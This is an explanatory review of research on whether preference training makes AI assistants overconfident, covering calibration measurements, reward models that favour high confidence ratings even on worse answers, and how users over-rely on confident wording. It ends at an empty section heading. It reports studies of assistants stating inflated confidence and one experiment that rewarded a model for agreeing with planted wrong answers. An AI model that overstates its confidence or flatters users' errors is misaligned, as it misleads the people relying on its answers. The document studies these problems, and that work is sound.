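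Training an assistant with a reward model that scores hedged answers lower doesn't necessarily make it state higher confidence. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama assistant with the reward model Skywork-Llama-8B, and its average stated confidence stayed at its starting level of 80%. Confidence rose to 84% only when they added a penalty for long answers, which shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41% at the same time.

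Lamparth and colleagues point out that a length penalty discourages hedging, because hedges add words. The assistant's developer had already tuned it before their experiment, so it may have used few hedges to begin with. An assistant's stated confidence can also stay the same while it hedges less, since the two often don't match.

### How users respond to confident wording

Users matter because they act on the answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared users' confidence in an answer with the model's own. The researchers measured the model's confidence by the probability it assigned to its chosen answer or, for trivia questions, to the statement that its answer was true. They showed people the question and the model's explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The study had 301 participants and used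 GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Google's PaLM 2.

People overestimated how often the models were right. Their judgments were also less accurate than the models' own probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers chose questions with a wide range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People might overestimate an assistant less when it is usually correct.

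In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write nine explanations for the same answer, combining three lengths with three levels of certainty. People trusted the answer more when the wording was more certain and when the explanation was longer, although length was unrelated to accuracy. When the wording matched the model's own confidence, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at spotting wrong answers. Training that removes hedges reflecting real doubt therefore deprives users of useful information.

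Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested whether people respond to confident wording the same way in other languages. They showed hard geography questions to 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese, both in English and in the other language. Participants saw only the opening of the AI's reply and decided whether to rely on it. The researchers also measured how often GPT-4o was wrong when it used strong boosters (words that express high certainty). They multiplied this error rate by the rate at which participants relied on boosted replies to estimate how often people would rely on a boosted answer that was wrong.

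| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People rely on a boosted answer | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's boosted answers that are wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Estimated reliance on wrong answers | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The estimate for Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, was 25% in English and 55% in Japanese. Multiplying the rates assumes that people are as likely to avoid right answers as wrong ones. That is reasonable here because they couldn't see the answers and were unlikely to know the right ones.

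The Japanese result is surprising because GPT-4o was more cautious in Japanese, where hedges made up 59% of its expressions of confidence. But the same people who distrusted hedges in English were more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese. Hedging is more common in Japanese, so readers may take it as politeness rather than doubt. Rathi and colleagues conclude that more hedging doesn't automatically protect users. Similarly, in economic models of forecasting, a cautious report is less informative once the audience expects everyone to be cautious.

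Users can also learn from experience how far to trust an assistant's wording. Zhou and colleagues had people play 50 rounds of a trivia game with an AI helper. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing if they chose to look the answer up. After each round, they found out whether they had decided well. When the helper sounded sure only when it was right and hedged only when it was wrong, players soon relied on 99% of its confident answers and about 1% of its hedged ones.

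Another group had a helper that used boosters with five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds and then used hedges and boosters correctly. In the later rounds, these players made the right decision 86% of the time, compared with 98% for a third group whose helper had instead hedged five right answers. Each group had only about 25 players, but the difference suggests that misplaced confidence damages trust for longer than misplaced doubt.

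These players found out immediately when the helper's confidence was unjustified. A rater who only compares two answers usually doesn't find out, so an assistant can win the comparison with a confident mistake that would later lose a user's trust.

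## Does preference training make models less calibrated?

Assistants are usually less well calibrated than their base models, which have had only initial training on text. But preference training is only one part of post-training, the process that turns a base model into an assistant, and most studies compare models before and after the whole process. The few studies that isolate preference training differ on how much it harms calibration, partly because they measure different forms of confidence.

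### Where the claim comes from

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested base models from the AI company Anthropic. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and used the probability a model assigned to each letter as its confidence in that option. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects, even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

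The lettered format was important because without it, a model splits its probability between wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". A low probability for either wording then needn't mean uncertainty about the answer. Calibration also became much worse when the researchers replaced one of the options with "none of the above".

Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested models with preference training too. These looked miscalibrated, but a simple correction made them fairly well calibrated on several tests. The correction raises the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options:

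new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1/temperature)

They used a temperature of 2.5, which lowers a model's confidence without changing which option it favours. For example, a split of 95% "true" and 5% "false" becomes 76% and 24%. Since this single adjustment could correct most of the miscalibration, preference training seems to have inflated the models' confidence fairly evenly, while leaving it higher for answers that were more likely to be correct.

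OpenAI published the best-known comparison in 2023, when it released GPT-4. The test used part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with four options per question. The expected calibration error (ECE) of GPT-4's token probabilities was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 afterwards, an increase of about tenfold from a very low level.

OpenAI counted the model's confidence in all four options, which makes the error look smaller than counting only the chosen answer would. Suppose a model gives its favourite option 90% and splits the other 10% equally, but the favourite is right only 70% of the time. Its confidence in the favourite is 20 points too high, and its confidence in each of the other three is 6.7 points too low, so the average gap is 10 points. By the same reasoning, GPT-4's 7.4-point error could mean it was about 15 points overconfident in the answers it chose.

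This comparison can't show that raters' preferences caused the loss. OpenAI gave no figures for the stages in between, and its reinforcement learning also used rewards from automated safety classifiers.

### What a multiple-choice test leaves out

A model can have well-calibrated probabilities for lettered options and still use overconfident wording. When Zhou and colleagues tried the same kind of correction, raising the temperature to its maximum, the assistants they tested still used more boosters than hedges.

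Most questions also don't come with lettered options. For an open question, researchers can ask the assistant how confident it is, or ask the question many times and count how often it gives the same answer. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared the two methods on five assistants with preference training. They sampled ten answers to each question and used the most common answer's share as the model's probability. They also asked the assistants to state their confidence, either in a single best guess or in each of four guesses. The table shows the ECE on 1,000 science questions.

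| Assistant | Ten sampled answers | Stated confidence, one guess | Stated confidence, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

Stated confidence was often much better calibrated, but on these questions most of the improvement came from asking for four guesses. Tian and colleagues took the idea from psychology research showing that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. With a single guess, both Claude models were less well calibrated on stated confidence than on sampled answers. On trivia questions, a single guess was enough to improve calibration for all five assistants, but on TruthfulQA every ECE was about 0.20 or higher even with four guesses.

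These results compare two ways of measuring the same assistant, so they don't show whether preference training made its stated confidence less calibrated. Tian and colleagues also compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-70B, and found that the chat version's token probabilities were generally less well calibrated. That comparison again covers all of post-training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

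### Newer models and stated confidence

Later work is less favourable to stated confidence. Karmakar and Chatterjee, for example, found that it was far more inflated than token probability on hard exam questions. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, used MMLU to test base and post-trained versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They ran the post-trained versions with and without the chat template, the markers that separate a user's messages from the assistant's.

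They measured confidence in four ways: the token probability of each option, the probability of "true" when they asked the model whether an answer was right, a stated percentage, and a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". The table averages the ECE over the six models.

| Form of confidence | Base | Post-trained, no chat template | Post-trained, with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the option | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |
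| Probability of "true" | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.548 | 0.608 |
| Verbal scale | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 |

Calibration worsened on every measure, although the post-trained models answered more questions correctly. The size of the decline varied widely between models. For token probability, expected calibration error rose with the chat template from 0.057 to 0.109 for the larger Llama and from 0.062 to 0.421 for the smallest Gemma.

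The stated percentages look especially bad partly because the researchers asked about all four options in turn, and only one of them was right. A model that said 85% every time would have an ECE of 0.60. Tian and colleagues asked only about the assistant's own guesses, so an assistant could do reasonably well on their test and still be far too confident in wrong answers that a researcher supplies. The base models' stated percentages were also poorly calibrated, so post-training accounts for only about a third of the final error on that measure.

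### Calibration at the level of meaning

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured how confident models are in their answers to open-ended questions. They put each question to a model 50 times, grouped answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the model is 70% confident in Paris. They ran more than 650 experiments on four families of models, using mathematics and factual questions.

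Base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were nearly always well calibrated. Even small models, with fewer than a billion parameters, did well, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by the way base models learn. Their training minimises a loss that is high when the model gives a low probability to the text that actually comes next. Suppose a model has confidence p in its favourite answer on a group of questions, and is right on a share a of them. The part of its loss that depends on this confidence is

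loss = −a ln(p) − (1 − a) ln(1 − p)

If a model is 70% confident but right only 60% of the time, its loss is 0.696. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They assume that training finds any such adjustments that are easy to learn, which is plausible but only partly proved.

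The improvement is easy to learn only if the model can predict how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing. It usually can when asked for a capital city, but not when given a mathematics problem it has to work through. When base models reasoned step by step on mathematics, they became underconfident. For example, if 30 of 50 attempts reach the same answer and the rest reach various others, the model's confidence in that answer is only 60%, even though the most common answer in such cases is almost always right.

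Post-trained assistants that reasoned step by step were underconfident on school mathematics and overconfident on competition problems. Comparing a base model that answers directly with an assistant that reasons first would therefore mix the effects of training and reasoning.

The theory also covers instruction tuning if the model learns by imitating example answers, because that stage minimises the same loss. It gives no reason to expect calibration after preference training or verifiable-reward training, but doesn't rule it out. In the experiments, many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

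Nakkiran and colleagues separated the effects of the training stages by comparing three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model: the base model, a version trained on example answers, and that version after direct preference optimization (DPO). The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This is good evidence that preference training alone can harm calibration, though it comes from a single model.

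### Which stage does the damage?

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, 2023) reached almost the opposite conclusion about LLaMA-7B, an early model from Meta. They measured token probabilities on ordinary text, on facts from Wikipedia and on MMLU. Instruction tuning made calibration worse, and it kept getting worse as training continued. Three further rounds of RLHF did not worsen it significantly.

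The instruction data may explain part of the disagreement. Instruction tuning harmed calibration most when it used Alpaca, a set of similar, machine-written examples. A more varied set written by volunteers did less harm, and after one pass through it the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the base model. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory predicts calibration only on questions that resemble the training text, so training on a narrow set of examples could make calibration worse.

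Zhu and colleagues' RLHF was also fairly light, because they trained only a small set of added parameters. The same method had also reduced the damage to calibration from instruction tuning. GPT-4, rather than people, ranked the answers used to train the reward model. Their result shows that RLHF need not make calibration worse, but stronger training might have had a larger effect.

Two newer papers support the conclusion of Nakkiran and colleagues. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) followed a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters through its training stages and found significant overconfidence after DPO. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that training a small Qwen3 assistant to imitate correct answers produced well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and two reinforcement learning methods made the model overconfident. However, its DPO experiment used correct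 answers as the preferred ones and wrong or blank answers as the rejected ones, so it tested the training method without the influence of raters' tastes.

Preference training seems to have a small effect on the calibration of stated confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) compared models before and after PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm most associated with RLHF. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell in five of six comparisons with Llama 3 8B and rose slightly in all three with Mistral 7B.

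Changes in accuracy explain the mixed results. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. The table applies this to three of the nine comparisons.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, school mathematics with reasoning | 54.8% → 73.9% | 0.437 → 0.257 | 98.5% → 99.6% |
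| Llama 3 8B, science | 87.3% → 91.1% | 0.093 → 0.068 | 96.6% → 97.9% |
| Mistral 7B, common sense | 77.4% → 77.5% | 0.163 → 0.177 | 93.7% → 95.2% |

By this calculation, average confidence rose by 1.0 to 1.5 points in all nine comparisons. Whether the ECE rose or fell depended on whether accuracy improved by more than that. Preference training raised the models' stated confidence, but it was already near the maximum, so it could rise only a little.

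### Models released in 2025 and 2026

Developers now rarely publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the public reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The reports for all nine included results on dozens of benchmarks, but none included calibration figures. Researchers outside these companies can test the finished assistants, but without the base models they can't tell how much calibration was lost in training.

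The finished assistants vary widely in calibration. On a set of proof tasks, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found the lowest expected calibration error for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 (both 0.12), followed by Claude Opus 4.5 (0.13). It concluded that none of the models it tested was well calibrated.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested assistants on questions whose supporting evidence was either clean or buried. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. When the evidence was buried, it gave a confidence below 90% for only 5 of 123 answers, and four of those five were wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated with clean evidence and mildly overconfident with buried evidence. Post-training therefore doesn't have to leave an assistant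 badly overconfident.

A much larger gap appeared on research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it resolved only 10.3%, for an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.513. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.092 it would have scored by estimating 10.3% for every conjecture.

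Selecting problems with high estimates probably made this result worse. If a model's estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, this selection will pick mostly overestimates, so even a model with no general bias would look overconfident. However, this effect is unlikely to account for a gap of 51 points.

These figures can't show whether newer models are better calibrated than older ones, because the questions differ so much in difficulty. The ECE also depends on how many groups researchers sort the answers into, as *ConfidenceBench* (2026) notes.

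### The evidence by form of confidence

The loss of calibration from post-training as a whole is clearest in token probabilities. The evidence that isolates preference training comes mostly from small or old models, and the size of the effect depends on which form of confidence researchers measure.

| Form of confidence | Source | Models | Change | Does it isolate preference training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
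| Token probability | OpenAI | GPT-4 (2023) | ECE 0.007 → 0.074 | No |
| Token probability | Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 (2024–25) | Average ECE 0.06 → 0.22 | No |
| Token probability | Zhu and colleagues | LLaMA-7B (2023) | No significant loss from RLHF | Yes |
| Agreement among sampled answers | Nakkiran and colleagues | Mistral-7B (2023) | Significant miscalibration after DPO | Yes |
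| Stated percentage | Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 (2024–25) | Average ECE 0.39 → 0.61 | No |
| Stated confidence | *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* | Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B (2023–24) | Confidence up 1.0 to 1.5 points; ECE up or down | Yes |
| Stated confidence | *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* | GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | About 16 points overconfident; no base model to compare | No |
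| Hedges and boosters | Zhou and colleagues | GPT-3 family (2020–22) | From mostly hedges to mostly boosters | Yes, as far as OpenAI's descriptions of the models show |

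## Is the raters' taste for confidence the cause?

If raters favour answers that sound sure, preference training could make an assistant overconfident. But other parts of training could do the same, so the loss of calibration alone doesn't show that raters are the cause. It would be stronger evidence if the reward favoured confidence whatever the quality of the answer, and if confidence fell when researchers corrected the reward. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, by Leng and colleagues, shows both, and its experiment is the closest so far to a causal test.

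### Reward models favour high confidence ratings

Leng and colleagues took nearly 3,000 pairs of answers, one better and one worse, from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. They added a prompt that asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 10. They then attached random ratings to the answers, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. In some comparisons, the two texts were identical except for the rating.

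| | ArmoRM | Llama 3 reward model | Tulu 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the better answer when there are no ratings | 92% | 83% | 75% |
| Prefers the high rating on a better answer | 97% | 97% | 60% |
| Prefers the high rating on a worse answer | 87% | 94% | 59% |
| Picks the worse answer when it has the high rating and the better one has the low rating | 59% | 52% | 36% |

Tulu 2, an assistant trained with DPO, can serve as a reward model because the amount by which training raised an answer's probability works as a score. It mildly preferred high confidence ratings, but the two ordinary reward models nearly always chose the higher rating, even on bad answers. The confidence ratings alone cut ArmoRM's success at picking the better answer from 92% to 41%.

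This is a preference of the reward models, and the raters may not share it. Preference data rarely contain confidence ratings, so these models were probably never trained on a rater's choice between a confidence rating of 9 and one of 2. They may have extended the raters' mild dislike of hedges to low numbers, or learned that high ratings of any kind go with good texts. A low rating from an honest writer would also be a fair reason to doubt an answer, and nothing in the texts showed that these ratings were random. Whatever the preference's origin, a reward model that has it rewards an assistant for stating high confidence.

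### What happened when the reward was corrected

Leng and colleagues then trained two small instruction-tuned models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with the PPO algorithm. In one version, all the prompts were ordinary. In a second, a quarter of the single-turn prompts also asked for a confidence rating, so the reward model's preference could affect the ratings directly. They repeated the second version with two corrections to the reward.

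Their correction, PPO-M, changes the reward model. They added high and low confidence ratings to copies of preferred and rejected answers, then trained the reward model to score the high-confidence copy above the low-confidence one when the answer was preferred, and below it when the answer was rejected. Afterwards, the reward model scored the high-confidence copy higher for 38% of rejected answers, down from 94%, and picked the better answer about as often as before.

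PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the calculation. It removes the rating from the answer, scores what is left, and then adjusts the score:

reward = score + 2 × (score − average score) × (confidence − 0.5)

The average is a running average of recent scores, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. An answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8 if the assistant states 90% confidence and loses 0.6 if it states 20%. An answer that scores one point below average loses 0.8 at 90% confidence and gains 0.6 at 20%. Neither method requires knowing which answers are correct, since both use a good score or a rater's approval as a sign that confidence is justified.

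The table averages results over six question sets, which the models answered both directly and with step-by-step reasoning. Implied confidence is again accuracy plus ECE, which overstates the confidence of a model that is underconfident at some confidence levels.

| Training | Llama: ECE | Llama: implied confidence | Mistral: ECE | Mistral: implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 0.387 | 93.6% | 0.369 | 95.4% |
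| RLHF, ordinary prompts | 0.355 | 94.7% | 0.369 | 96.4% |
| RLHF, some prompts ask for confidence | 0.403 | 99.2% | 0.373 | 96.9% |
| Same prompts, PPO-M | 0.315 | 91.8% | 0.299 | 89.6% |
| Same prompts, PPO-C | 0.271 | 86.8% | 0.324 | 92.2% |

With the uncorrected reward and prompts that asked for confidence, Llama's stated confidence was near certainty on almost everything. Its AUROC fell from 0.56 to 0.52, close to chance. PPO-M brought it back to 0.56. Both corrections lowered the ECE in all 24 comparisons with the uncorrected reward on the same prompts, while average accuracy changed by less than two points. The reward therefore affects stated confidence, at least in models of this size.

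It's harder to say how much of the overconfidence comes from the reward model's preference. PPO-M and PPO-C both remove that preference, but they also add one for low confidence on poor answers. The added preference probably explains why confidence fell below its pre-RLHF level. A neutral reward that didn't depend on the ratings would show how much the original preference contributed, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

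Most of the overconfidence was also there before RLHF started. After instruction tuning alone, Llama's implied confidence was 93.6%, although it got only 55% of the answers right. RLHF with ordinary prompts raised that confidence by only about one percentage point. Lamparth and colleagues saw no rise in stated confidence when they trained an assistant on general prompts with a reward model that penalises hedges. This may be because a reward model can score a confidence rating only if the assistant writes one.

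In a further experiment, Leng and colleagues gave more preference training to a version of Mistral 7B that had already gone through DPO and had an average ECE of 0.362. Ordinary training on new pairs, without comparisons between high and low ratings, lowered the ECE to 0.283. Adding those comparisons lowered it to 0.224. More than half of the improvement therefore came from ordinary preference data, so preference training doesn't always raise stated confidence.

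### How training sharpens probabilities without a taste for confidence

Preference training can also make token probabilities too extreme even when nobody has judged how sure an answer sounds. This is because developers train the model to maximise the reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

At the best possible policy, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the objective. This means that reward − β × log(new probability ÷ old probability) has to be the same for every answer. Solving for the new probability gives

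new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is a form of Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 70% and another 30%, and the first answer's reward is 0.2 points higher. With so small a gap, raters would prefer the first answer 55% of the time. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds by e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. The odds rise from 7:3 to about 52:3, which brings the first answer's probability to 94.5%.

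In the Bayesian reading, setting β to 0.1 counts the evidence from one rater ten times. With β at 1, the evidence would count once and the probability would rise only to 74%. With β at 0.02, the value Lamparth and colleagues used, it would exceed 99.99% if training reached the optimum.

Whether the result is overconfident depends on why the reward gap exists. Suppose the model was calibrated at first, so that its top answer was right on 70% of such questions. If the reward always goes to the more familiar answer, the model ends up 94.5% confident but is still right only 70% of the time.

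If the reward always goes to the right answer instead, the model becomes more accurate. On questions where its top answer was wrong, that answer's probability falls from 70% to 24%, and the right answer now has 76%. The model then ranks the right answer first every time but with less than full confidence, so it is underconfident. Sharpening causes overconfidence only when the reward doesn't reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. That is likely on hard questions, because raters miss many factual errors and developers usually build the reward model from the same instruction-tuned model as the assistant. Both models are therefore likely to rate the same wrong answers highly.

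The formula can also explain why a single temperature setting repairs much of the damage. If the reward rises with the logarithm of an answer's old probability, at a rate k, the formula becomes

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + k/β)

With k at 0.15 and β at 0.1, the exponent is 2.5. A temperature of 2.5, which Kadavath and colleagues used to correct their preference-trained models, would exactly cancel it.

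The same arithmetic applies to wording, but here the raters' reactions to hedges matter. Zhou and colleagues' counts imply a reward gap of at most about 0.2 between plain and hedged texts. Suppose an assistant hedges half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones. With that gap and β at 0.1, those shares would fall to 12% and 1.5%. A hedge would still be a useful warning, but 88% of wrong answers would come without one, up from 50%.

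If raters didn't care about hedges, this reward gap would be zero and the assistant would keep its hedges. Its token probabilities would still become sharper, because raters would prefer some answers to others for their content.

### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme case of this process "preference collapse". If 51% of people prefer one answer to another, a model that only maximises the reward will give the majority's answer every time. The penalty for moving away from the starting model reduces this effect, but it also carries over that model's biases. Xiao and colleagues show that the distortion remains even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, so better raters wouldn't remove it.

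They also compared pairs of random responses from Llama-2-7B. The starting model usually put nearly all the probability on one response in each pair, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suggest length is one reason, since longer texts have lower probabilities. But length can't explain collapse on a multiple-choice test, where every answer is a single letter.

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* argues that collapse affects multiple-choice tests anyway. After preference training, a model tends to put most of its probability on one option, whether or not that option is right. Four preference-trained models had expected calibration errors between 0.142 and 0.201 on a mix of exam questions. Choosing the best temperature for each model lowered these to between 0.060 and 0.113, an average reduction of about 54%.

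Roughly half of the error therefore looks like uniform sharpening, and the rest needs another explanation. The paper doesn't separate collapse from other effects of training. It excluded Meta's Llama 3.1 8B assistant partly because that model was already fairly well calibrated in the paper's tests, so severe collapse isn't inevitable.

Xiao and colleagues ran part of an experiment that could test whether sharpening causes the overconfidence. They replaced the usual penalty with one that makes the trained model match the reward model's preferences instead of exaggerating them, which cut the mismatch by 29% on Llama-2-7B. If sharpening is the cause, the same change should improve calibration even if the raters' taste stays the same, but they did not measure calibration.

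### Does a reward for sounding sure change token probabilities?

The raters' taste could still affect token probabilities indirectly, if training an assistant to sound sure also made those probabilities more extreme. Sahoo (2026) tested something close to this on Qwen3-8B in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*. The training mainly rewarded sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The model gained a point for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt and lost one for contradicting it. It could also earn up to half a point for words that express certainty.

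On 1,000 exam questions, the ECE of the model's token probabilities was 0.097 before this training and 0.103 afterwards, which isn't a statistically significant difference (p = 0.38). A control version that learned from correct trivia answers had an ECE of 0.099, which wasn't significantly different from 0.103 either.

Despite the paper's title, this result is no evidence of a collapse, but it isn't strong evidence against an effect, because the uncertainty is wide enough to include an increase of a few points. The training may also have been too weak. In a check beforehand, the model corrected the planted answer in two of three prompts, and Sahoo thinks this resistance limited the effect.

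The experiment also didn't test the more natural prediction, that a reward for certain-sounding words should first change the words. It measured only the probabilities of the letters A to D, which might have stayed the same even if an assistant had started writing "certainly" everywhere.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame the way developers grade their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so guessing raises the expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Suppose an assistant can answer 60 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it says "I don't know" to the other 40, and 68 on average if it guesses.

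Backus and Little's uninformed experts face a similar choice, because a wrong guess leaves them no worse off than admitting ignorance. For a language model, the scoring rule sets the penalty, so the result doesn't depend on what anyone infers from a mistake. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, gave partial credit but might still score "I don't know" below a fairly good answer with errors in it.

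This account explains why models answer when they should abstain, but it explains less well why they then claim to be 95% sure. On a multiple-choice test, "probably B" earns the same point as "B", and stating 50% confidence doesn't lower the score. The grading gives a model no reason to warn the user, but also little reason to exaggerate. Developers choose and tune their models with these tests in mind, so an effect is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues offer an argument about incentives, not a training experiment.

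"Why Language Models Hallucinate" shows that many errors start before any rater sees an answer. Some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Raters and graders didn't create these errors, though they may be the reason a model doesn't say when it is unsure.

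### Overconfidence when a program gives the reward

Verifiable-reward training is a cleaner comparison because nobody rates the wording. If raters' taste for confidence were the only cause of overconfidence, this training shouldn't increase it.

For *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), Ma, Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and tested it on a 2024 mathematics competition, with eight attempts at each problem. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so it was almost equally confident in all its answers.

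Better accuracy alone can lower the ECE, so Ma and colleagues also used a version that counts only the groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy. The model was already badly overconfident before training, as Leng and colleagues' models were, and training made it somewhat worse, raising this measure from 0.312 to 0.362.

The reward explains why. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If seven of ten attempts are right, the algorithm gives each right attempt a weight of +0.65 and each wrong one −1.53, which makes the right answer more likely next time. These adjustments stop only when all the attempts earn the same reward. If the model stayed at 70% because the problem was hard, the algorithm would keep penalizing the other 30% of its attempts.

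Ma and colleagues show that, without a term to preserve variety, a model can achieve the best possible score by putting all its probability on a single response. They claim to have proved that every optimal model does this, but a model that spread its probability over several correct responses would score just as well. On a problem with one solution, those responses would all have the same final answer, so the model would still put all its probability on that answer.

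That certainty would be justified on the training problems. On new problems, the model is just as certain but less often right. Training with this reward has led it to settle on one answer, without ever penalising it for being certain of a wrong one.

Raters' preferences could still be a cause of overconfidence despite this result, because both kinds of training can produce it. But recent reasoning models have typically had both, so their overconfidence is weak evidence about what raters like. Qwen3-8B had also been through other post-training before this experiment, which may explain its high initial confidence.

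### Confidence in the model's own answers

An assistant also tends to be more confident in an answer that appears to be its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six open models the same multiple-choice questions with the same suggested answers, which appeared in the user's message in one version and in the assistant's in the other. They then asked each model how likely the answer was to be right.

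| How the model expressed its confidence | Extra confidence in its "own" answer: six open models | Extra confidence in its "own" answer: GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 11.2 points |
| Verbal scale | 26.8 points | 22.2 points |

The researchers again asked about all four options in turn, so the confidence in them should have added up to 100%. The total was 198% to 315%, depending on the measure, compared with 135% to 243% when the answers came from the user. The effect also appeared on school mathematics and on questions without listed options.

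A sycophantic assistant would have been more confident in the user's answer, so sycophancy can't explain this. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having given an answer as a sign that it was sure of that answer. In ordinary use, this inference would be reasonable, because a model's own answers are right more often than options picked at random. The experiment made it misleading by attributing to the model answers it hadn't chosen.

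Moving the answer to the user's message lowers an assistant's confidence without any retraining, so part of its overconfidence depends on how the conversation presents the answer. But the experiment doesn't show why assistants are more confident in answers presented as their own. Preference training could have created or strengthened this tendency if raters prefer assistants that stand by their answers. The effect also can't account for most of the calibration lost in token probabilities, since most of that loss appeared even without the chat template.

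### Habits from human text

Models may also state high confidence because they imitate how people express confidence, a suggestion Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite from a 2024 study by Xiong and colleagues. If people rarely write "I'm 35% sure", a model that learned from their writing will rarely produce it.

The best evidence for the imitation account is that the base models' stated percentages were poorly calibrated before any rater had influenced them. But base models may simply be bad at stating their confidence as a percentage, and imitation is only one possible reason for that.

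Models' habit of stating high confidence is hard to train away. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) took ten responses per question from three small open models and found that fewer than 5% stated a confidence below 0.5. Most of the rest used the same few high values, whether the answer was right or wrong. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does some of the time, so even when the models were rewarded for good calibration, they mostly switched from one high number to another.

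*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found something similar inside the models. It traced inflated stated confidence to a small set of internal components that respond the same way whether or not the answer is right. Changing only the ten most important ones improved calibration considerably. The paper suggests that post-training may have strengthened the tendency, but it studied only instruction-tuned models, with no base models for comparison.

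### Which explanation fits which form of confidence

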